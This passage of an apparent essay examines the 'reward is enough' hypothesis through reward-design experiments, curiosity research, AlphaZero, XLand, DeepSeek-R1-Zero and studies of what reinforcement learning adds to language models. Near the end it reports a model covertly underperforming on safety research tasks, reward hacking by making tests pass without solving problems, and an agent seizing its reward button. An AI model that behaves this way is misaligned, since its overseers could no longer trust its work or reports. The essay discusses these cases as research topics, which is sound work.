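| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

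The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, and gave more reward when the other box was already open. Agents with this function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. Singh and colleagues had made running more productive by choosing a closing probability at which a box took ten steps to close on average, while the trip between boxes usually took fewer.

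In a second version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. During that time the food-only reward was the same at every step whatever the agent did, so it gave the agent no reason to go near a box. The winning reward was slightly less negative when the agent opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer would probably have called play or curiosity. When food appeared, they already knew where to go.

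Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as working for food, from intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake. Singh and colleagues concluded that the two differ only in degree. Eating, sex and play are only predictors of reproductive success, though eating and sex are more directly linked to it than play is.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Another experiment in the 2010 paper shows how badly the designer's own objective can work as a reward. A simulated bird lives on nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, out of sight until the bird gets there. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks, but the model assumes that the current observation contains everything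 relevant, so the bird can't take account of having just looked in a corridor and found nothing.

The candidate rewards combined two terms. The first was 1 when the bird had just eaten. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so it was 0 for an immediate repetition and 0.9 for one after ten steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on unrepeated actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
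|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for food did far worse than one that wandered at random. Its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. The best reward function put most of its weight on doing something different, which made the bird search the corridors systematically, and just enough on eating to make it stop for a worm.

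*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared this bird with one that keeps track of where a worm could be. Over a longer run, the bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step and the bird with the best reward ate 0.075, about 65 percent as many. So the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

They then let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. In this world, the bird never needs to look more than eight steps ahead to reach a worm. A bird that doesn't plan at all moves at random whatever its reward, and a bird that plans eight steps ahead does as well as possible with a reward for food alone. A different reward helped only between these extremes, where it sometimes helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

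Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would not need a reward different from the designer's objective. This follows almost directly from their definitions, because an unlimited designer can choose the policy that scores highest on the objective, and no reward can improve on that. The claim is more interesting for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. If it knows how common each kind of environment is and reasons perfectly, it too does best by pursuing the objective directly. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, had similarly argued that a person who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would leave the most descendants by wanting descendants. Nobody has that understanding at birth, so evolution does better by making people want food and sex.

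This explains the squirrel's reward better than "Reward is enough" does. A squirrel has few offspring, and by the time they arrive it has taken an enormous number of actions that might have contributed. Hunger is a much earlier signal of whether it is doing well.

### Evaluations that evolve

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote down the objective and searched for a reward themselves. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already run a simulation in 1991 without doing either. Their agents lived among plants, carnivores, trees and walls, and reproduced if they gathered enough energy. Each agent inherited two small neural networks, one that chose its actions and changed as the agent learned, and one that evaluated its current situation and stayed fixed for life. The agent became more likely to repeat an action if the evaluation rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. The reward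 was therefore the change in the agent's inherited evaluation, much as the reward in the proof about von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is the change in utility. No one told the agents that plants were good, but those whose evaluations were badly wrong left fewer descendants.

Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned survived longest, followed closely by those that only learned, and then by those that only evolved. They suggested that evolving a good evaluation is easier than evolving good behavior, since "being near plants is good" is simpler to encode than all the movements that lead to a plant. In one population they watched for millions of steps, agents at first had to learn to approach plants. Eventually they inherited the behavior, and the evaluations their ancestors had used to learn it began to drift.

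The original report included no statistical tests and left out many settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran each kind of agent 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out.

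| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Among the neural agents, adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, and agents that evolved without learning did worse than those that did neither. Agents with rule lists that learned but did not evolve outlasted neural agents that did both. Because the rule lists replaced both the evaluation and the choice of actions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. It does suggest that how an agent represents its world can matter more than whether evolution has tuned its reward, at least over 2,000 steps, which is very little time for evolution to work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's results support Ackley and Littman's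 ranking of the three main methods, but they are weak evidence that evolved rewards account for most of an agent's success.

### Curiosity and its failures

Other researchers skip the search and design an intrinsic reward by hand. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in a paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to learn reusable skills before they needed them, as children do. Most designs reward novelty, prediction errors or learning progress.

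A novelty reward shrinks as the agent revisits a situation. Its best-known success is in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported that a standard agent found only two rooms of the game, while the same agent with a novelty reward explored fifteen.

A prediction-error reward is higher when the agent's predictions are less accurate. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed curious machines of this kind around 1990, recognized early on that they would be attracted to random noise. The static on an untuned television is unpredictable, so an agent would keep getting reward for watching it. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel. The agent became much slower at finding the goal. Novelty rewards can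 fail in the same way, because each pattern of static is new.

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward learning progress, meaning the reduction in error. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the agent watches | Error yesterday | Error today | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New toy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

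An agent that seeks errors watches the static, while one that seeks progress plays with the toy until it has nothing more to learn from it. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built a reward for progress into a robot dog in 2007. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes the dog as shifting its attention to progressively more difficult situations.

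Progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare its errors over time and decide which experiences count as the same activity. An agent rewarded for progress can also forget the toy and earn the same reward again by relearning it, like the marathon runner who slips back in order to improve again. Subtracting reward for forgetting would prevent this, but it would also penalize an agent with limited memory, which has to forget some things to learn others.

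Ady and colleagues argue that existing methods also miss part of human curiosity. A person's curiosity is about a particular thing she doesn't know, such as how a dark stain got on a wall, and it ends when she finds out. But she comes to value the places that make her curious. A reader who finishes a good novel doesn't want to read it again, but she goes back to the bookstore where she found it. An ordinary novelty reward would make the bookstore less attractive with each visit.

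An experiment by Sorg and colleagues suggests there may be no single right formula for a reward function. Their simulated bird had to cross a grid with a dark room in the middle, where it couldn't tell two squares apart, so its model was wrong there. The best reward included a large *penalty* for model errors and a small bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried. With this reward, the bird went around the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for a food-only reward and 0.0903 for the best bird that avoids the room.

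Sorg and colleagues designed the penalty so that randomness alone would not trigger it. If a move works 90 percent of the time and the model has the right probability, the model's error is 0.1 when the move works and −0.9 when it fails, and the average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Errors that don't average to zero show that the model is wrong. A curious agent would be drawn to places with such errors, which is useful only if it can improve its model there. This bird should avoid them, because its model had no way to represent the difference between the two squares and so could not improve.

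In an interview with Yicai and other media on July 19, 2026, Sutton described babies as working through a series of small problems they set themselves, and moving on when they can learn nothing more from a toy. Asked why nobody had managed to build what babies do, he said it would be transformative to give an agent a measure of its own learning progress and turn that into an internal reward. The idea is more than thirty years old, so the difficulty must be in making it work outside small worlds, and Sutton didn't explain how to do that.

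### Rewards that machines learn or write

Simulating whole lives for each of 54,000 rewards is practical only in tiny worlds. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, found a more efficient method. Their algorithm estimates how a small change to the reward would alter the agent's behavior, and therefore its score on the designer's objective. It then adjusts the reward in the direction that improves the score, all within the agent's single lifetime. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents with large neural networks, which learned from the game's score plus a learned reward. These agents did better than agents trained on the score alone in most, but not all, of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

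A designer who uses computing power to find a better reward could have used it to improve the agent instead. Bratman and colleagues tested this tradeoff and found that an agent with a fixed computing budget did better when it used part of the budget to improve its reward than when it used all of it to pursue the objective.

In "What can learned intrinsic rewards capture?" (2020), Zheng and colleagues, who included Silver and Singh, learned rewards over many lifetimes and then gave them to new agents. Because the rewards contained knowledge of what to aim for, they still worked for different kinds of agents and when the effects of actions changed. Copied policies didn't adapt in this way, since they contained knowledge of how to act, which becomes useless when the same actions have different effects.

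Machines can also write rewards as computer programs. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, evolved such programs by recombining and mutating them, and found some that helped agents learn more easily than the natural reward for the task. Language models have made the search much less random. In Eureka, a system that Nvidia researchers and others presented in 2023, a language model reads the code of a simulated robot's world and writes several reward programs. The system trains a robot with each, and the model revises the programs based on the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts in 83 percent of 29 tasks. People still provided F, the score for success in each task, so Eureka automated only the search for r*.

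Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that in many complex, open-ended environments nobody can know the right reward functions in advance. He simulated a population whose members revised their own rewards as they learned. Without outside intervention, the members gave up a behavior that their original reward favored but that was harming them, and they responded appropriately to new objects. In the same year, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and had a machine discover the learning rule. The rule it found outperformed rules designed by human researchers on a standard set of Atari games. An outer search can evidently improve either the reward or the learning rule, so a gain from a better reward doesn't show that the reward was what needed improving.

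Programs may also describe the goals that people invent. In "Goals as reward-producing programs" (2025), Guy Davidson and colleagues asked people to make up games in a simulated room full of toys and furniture. They translated each game into a program that watches a player and awards points. For example, a program for throwing balls into a bin checks that the player held the ball, that the ball then flew through the air and that it ended up in the bin. Such a reward depends on a sequence of events, so it is not generally Markov unless the state records what has happened so far. Davidson and colleagues then trained a model to recognize what human games have in common and used it to generate new ones. When the new games were of the same general types as the human games, people who rated them couldn't tell the two apart.

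Abel and Ho point out that this approach fits Sutton's reward hypothesis while adding structure to it. That structure helps explain how someone can have a goal nobody has had before, since a few parts can combine into an enormous number of games. But the model doesn't explain why people invent goals, only which goals they find natural.

### What selects the reward

The simulations suggest an account with two levels, in which selection favors whatever leaves more descendants and each animal learns from a separate reward that selection has shaped. This account fixes the squirrel example, but it changes what the reward explains. "Reward is enough" argues that an agent with a simple reward in a rich world would become curious because curiosity would bring it more reward. In the boxes experiment, however, the agents that played with empty boxes had a reward for opening them, and those with a simple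 reward for food didn't play with them. Reward maximization explains how the agents that played with boxes learned to find them, but their interest in boxes came from the search that selected their reward.

The hypothesis was interesting because it derived many abilities from one *simple* reward. If selection has to build a tendency into the reward, the pursuit of reward doesn't explain that tendency, even though an intrinsic reward is still a reward and the agent is still maximizing a single number.

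The search for a reward also depends on which terms its designers include. Singh and colleagues gave the bird's reward a term for unrepeated actions because they expected it to be useful, and the search only had to find its weight. The search could not have discovered the term if they had left it out. In nature, mutation has to supply these terms. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) raises the related difficulty that living agents typically have no fixed list of states for a reward to score. A person attends to the signal when crossing a road, but to which cars are free when hailing a taxi. If goals determine which differences an agent notices, selection has to shape what the agent perceives together with what it values.

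Evolution's objective doesn't need a further reward to explain it. Creatures that reproduce more become more common whether or not anything aims at this, so nothing has to choose reproductive success as an objective. Ackley and Littman's simulation had no line of code that scored an agent's life. The regress of explaining each reward by another therefore ends in selection, not in an agent maximizing its reward. For machines, the regress usually ends with people. Someone decided that Eureka's robots should walk or open a cabinet, and if the resulting reward doesn't match what they wanted, the robots may learn to exploit the difference.

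The two-level account helps with the charge of circularity. Given an animal's environment, its lifespan and the limits of its memory and planning, the optimal reward problem specifies in advance which reward should serve it best. For example, it predicts that a species whose food moves around should find unvisited places more rewarding than a species whose food stays in one place does, and that better planners should need fewer such incentives. Biologists rarely know an animal's limits well enough to calculate its optimal reward, and evolution may not have found that reward. But biologists can test comparisons like these without first inferring the reward from the behavior they want to explain.

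## Evidence from AI systems trained with rewards

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton conjectured that powerful agents would develop intelligence in practice if they learned by trial and error to maximize reward in a complex environment. A simulated bird on nine squares can't test this conjecture. Large AI systems are a better test, but their designers always supply something besides the reward, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributed.

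### AlphaZero

The main example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain how it learned from so little. A neural network takes in the board and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which is its estimate of the final result. AlphaZero then searches ahead, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried, and the search yields a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the result, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

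(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the game ended in a win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the value. The second term is smallest when the network's first impression of the moves matches the conclusion of the search. The next search then starts from better impressions and reaches better conclusions.

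Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. It used 5,000 specialized processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. It also independently discovered the twelve chess openings that people play most often. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero must have been much better at judging which positions were worth examining.

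This is strong evidence that a single reward can produce many skills within one game, but much weaker evidence that it can produce general abilities. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. The learning algorithm was general, but people designed it.

Roitblat complained that the designers had also supplied the rules, the search and the opponent. Later work shows that some of these matter more than others. In 2019, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented MuZero, which searched using a model of the game it had learned and played about as well as AlphaZero. It still received a list of the legal moves in the current position, but evidently it did not need the rules to look ahead. The search matters more. AlphaGo Zero, the program on which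 AlphaZero was based, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which means the version without search would almost never beat the version with it.

In self-play, a learner always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and can always learn something from the result. But self-play prepares the learner only for opponents like itself. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into misjudging groups of stones that formed a circle, and a human amateur could learn the method. KataGo had rarely needed to understand such positions when playing against itself. The argument from demand implies this weakness, since an agent develops only the abilities its environment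 demands.

### Millions of tasks in XLand

Two months after "Reward is enough" appeared, DeepMind's Open Ended Learning Team reported a broader result in "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" (2021). The team trained its agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, movable objects and other players. Each task gave the agent a goal, such as holding a yellow sphere or staying near a purple pyramid, and a reward for every step on which the goal was satisfied. In the last of five generations, each agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

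The team then tested the agents on tasks they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on all but a few of these tasks, which were impossible even for people. In unfamiliar situations they tried different things until something worked, and they sometimes used objects as simple tools.

XLand shows that reward can produce skills that carry over to new tasks. However, its agents became versatile by practicing on an enormous variety of goals, while the pebble collector in "Reward is enough" was supposed to become versatile by pursuing a single simple one. An automatic process also chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for each agent. The agents' versatility did not extend beyond XLand, and none of them could read a sentence or add two numbers.

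### Broad abilities from predicting text

The first systems that could do such things learned them from a different objective. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) only to predict the next token in human-written text. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate between languages, answer questions about history and add two-digit numbers without error, although OpenAI hadn't trained it separately for any of these tasks.

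Silver and his co-authors knew of GPT-3 when they wrote that learning from a fixed body of data may be enough only for problems "already to a large extent solved within the available data". Their example is a large dataset of squirrels collecting nuts, which is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

GPT-3 and its successors are strong evidence against the idea that learning from reward is the only practical route to broad abilities. One reply is to call each correct prediction a reward. The hypothesis then fits GPT-3 by definition, but it was meant to explain how language could arise from pursuing some other reward, such as food, and here the reward is for language itself. The training also involves no trial and error, because the predictions don't affect the text.

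The second reply is better. People wrote the text for their own purposes, so a model that predicts it well picks up abilities they needed for those purposes. On this account, GPT-3 got its abilities from agents who had needed them to get reward. But this makes GPT-3 evidence for the hypothesis only if people are reward maximizers, which has to be established some other way.

"Reward is enough" allows an agent to use signals other than reward, including predictions of what it will observe, if they help it get more reward later. On this view, learning to predict can be preparation for earning reward. It is not yet clear how much training with rewards adds to a model that has already learned from human text.

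### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In an unusually clean experiment reported in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passed its tests, and another, equally weighted, for laying out its reasoning in the required format. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

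For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward r with the group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

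On the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. The model also reasoned at much greater length and began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts this, because checking helps the model get the answer right. The reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some supervised training before releasing its main model, R1.

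However, the habit of checking may not have been new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mention several studies in which pretrained models already reflected on their own answers, and investigate whether the models' reasoning ability in general was also present before reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

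They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table uses made-up numbers to show how training can raise a model's score for a single attempt but lower it for many. Before training, the model solves problem A on 5 percent of attempts and problem B on 2 percent. After training, it solves A on 90 percent and never solves B.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
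|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models (the models before reinforcement learning) caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, the largest base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model beat its base model however many attempts each had. Yue and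 colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as currently practiced, makes good reasoning more likely but doesn't produce new kinds of reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. It finds that the trained models stay ahead at every number of attempts when the reasoning must also be correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to 25 hard arithmetic problems, finding valid reasoning for 24 of them. The sample is small and the problems are fairly elementary, but they saw the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing. Luck probably explains only some of the base models' success.

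Other researchers have reached conclusions similar to those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterward, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, though another 2,000 steps of training modestly improved reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly selects among reasoning patterns from pretraining, and that no new ones emerged.

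The findings of Yue and colleagues are about where the model's ability came from, and it is easy to read too much into them. By McCarthy's definition, the model in the table became much more capable. Suppose, similarly, that a student solves a kind of problem once in fifty attempts and can't tell which attempt is right. If a course then raised her success rate to nine in ten, nobody would say that she had the ability already.

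Two more recent studies used artificial tasks, so the researchers knew what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only if it ended on the right symbol. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to turn "bae" into "a" in one step, a valid shortcut that combines both rules and never appeared as a step in its training data.

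Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning but then leveled off, because it also copied any invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning discouraged those steps, since they were more common in failures. The researchers then repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Given 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Before training, it could solve few of these problems even in 1,024 attempts.

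The limit on length made these problems hard. With a higher limit, the pretrained models might have solved many of them one rule at a time. The experiments therefore show that reward can produce new and more efficient procedures, rather than only making old solutions more frequent. They do not show that reward can make a model solve problems that were beyond it in principle.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when such combinations can emerge. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu then used reinforcement learning to teach them to perform sequences of two to four operations. Before this step, Qu trained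 some copies of the models on 100 worked examples of such sequences. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No worked examples | 100 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |

Without worked examples, two of the models never produced a correct sequence, so they never got a reward and never improved. Gemma did improve. According to its training records, it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began, and those few successes earned enough reward for it to start learning.

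Qu's results make the earlier disagreement look much smaller. Reinforcement learning can build a great deal on occasional successes, but it has nothing to build on when a model never succeeds, like the agent in front of a door with a twenty-digit code. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise finds real gains only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses one remedy, arranging problems so that easier ones lead to harder ones, much as XLand's designers had done.

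AlphaZero could begin with random moves because every game ends in a result, and a random player sometimes beats another. A model that typed random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof. Pretraining makes correct proofs common enough for reward to be useful, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) doubts that reward could produce advanced reasoning from a model as weak as GPT-2 (2019). This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about powerful agents and doesn't specify a method. But reward has so far been effective in language models only after training on another objective had given them much of their ability.

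When a model is rewarded for correct mathematics and becomes good at mathematics, the result is uninformative, like the case "Reward is enough" sets aside, in which a machine is rewarded for identifying objects. Abilities that nobody rewarded directly, such as R1-Zero's checking and the shortcuts in the rewriting task, are more informative.

### Sutton's case against language models

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI had relied on human data and would increasingly have to learn from its own interactions with the world, over long streams of experience instead of short conversations. They wanted rewards to come from the consequences of an AI's actions. In their view, a person who tastes a cake gives better feedback than an expert who judges the recipe in advance, and a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. They also cited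 AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof supports their case for learning from experience, but it also shows how useful it can be to start from human data.

Sutton went further in a talk in Singapore, where he showed a video of a baby exploring its toys to illustrate how people, unlike language models, can generate new knowledge through experience, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). His earlier argument to Patel, that a system that only predicts has no goal, supports the same conclusion, because a system without a goal has no standard for judging one result of its exploration better than another.

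Sutton applied this to science in a speech in June 2026. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said ordinary generative AI produces variations but can't tell which are good.

The claim is narrower than the headline suggests. Sutton exempted systems that have some way to evaluate their output, and his examples of "true creativity and true discovery" included AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a language model. Since developers now routinely train their models with rewards and let them run programs and check results, few of the leading systems are generative AI in his restricted sense. Even a purely pretrained model can evaluate its output to some extent. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found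 in 2022 that large pretrained models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were correct. Sutton's point is stronger for problems where human text offers little guidance about what a good answer looks like.

In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wrote that they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's algorithms are supposed to learn continuously from experience without storing or replaying data. According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026), the company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton estimated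 in his conversation with Sequoia Capital that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed called training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

Oak Lab is at an early stage and has no results to judge it by yet. Its founders are right that today's models mostly stop learning when training ends. But many readers took *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for language models, which have improved steadily with more computing power. Sutton answers that language models also depend on human knowledge, and that methods that learn from experience will eventually overtake them. That may happen, but the methods he calls weak have made remarkable progress in the few months since he said so.

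### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science that the logic problem 3-SAT can't be solved in subexponential time. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) noted in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" that one of its models had found the core of a separate refutation with no human input. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier (November 2026) explained in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month.

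The solutions to these problems were not in the available data, so systems that begin by predicting human text can go on to find new solutions, at least in mathematics. This is consistent with what Sutton said in June, because mathematics has an excellent way of evaluating results. But it is evidence against any stronger claim that a system that starts by imitating people is limited to what people already know.

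The public doesn't know how much of this success is due to reward. OpenAI and Anthropic credit internal models for several of the results but have disclosed little about how they trained them. OpenAI certainly uses reinforcement learning to train related models. Its "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) describes a fault in GPT-6 Astra that grew during that stage. But the same results could have come from better pretraining, longer reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of solving, or some mixture of these. The test that Yue and colleagues used would help, but only the companies can run it. They would have to take the same model as it was before reinforcement learning, give it the same tools and a very large number of attempts, and see whether it ever found the proof.

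### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

An agent trained with a reward need not want the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), and cited the central sentence of "Reward is enough" as an example of the confusion. His argument starts from what reward does in a common kind of training, called policy gradient, to which GRPO belongs. In its simplest form, each update is

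change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here R is the reward, b is an average reward used for comparison, α sets the size of the step, and the last factor is the direction in weight space that makes action a more likely after history h. The reward controls how far the weights move and whether the change makes the action more or less likely. The network doesn't have to observe the reward or think about it.

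Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computation that led to the action, and that computation was probably about trash and cans. The robot may come to care about tidying, or about several things connected with it, and not about the button. It might even understand that seizing the button would bring endless reward and still leave it alone, as people can know that a drug is intensely pleasurable and refuse to try it.

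One reply is that the sentence in "Reward is enough" is true on its plain reading. Training favors agents that get more reward, and intelligence helps them get it, so their abilities serve reward whether or not the agents think about reward. A squirrel's memory serves reproduction in the same sense, although no squirrel aims to maximize its descendants. This seems right, so Turner's argument doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does undermine the inference from an agent's training to what it will try to do in a new situation.

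Other critics reply that some agents do pursue reward. AlphaZero's search picks moves by their estimated results, so changing the estimates changes its play without retraining. Turner excluded agents that plan explicitly, but training can also create something similar inside a network that has no built-in planner. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If its designer then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one. Now suppose the network can see its past rewards, and the designer switches the rewarded lever many times during training. After training ends, this network will pull the left lever a few times without reward and then change to the right. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks like this in 2016.

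The same update rule can therefore produce an agent that repeats its habits or one that follows the reward when it moves. Which one a designer gets depends on the network's memory and on how varied its training was. The designer can find out by moving the reward and watching what the agent does, as Meehl's Martian did. A varied world favors agents that follow the reward, so agents of the kind "Reward is enough" proposes are more likely than most to pursue reward itself.

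### A penalty on the wrong thing

Training strengthens behavior that earns reward, even if the designer wanted something else and whatever goals the agent develops. A system may therefore earn a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to penalize such shortcuts.

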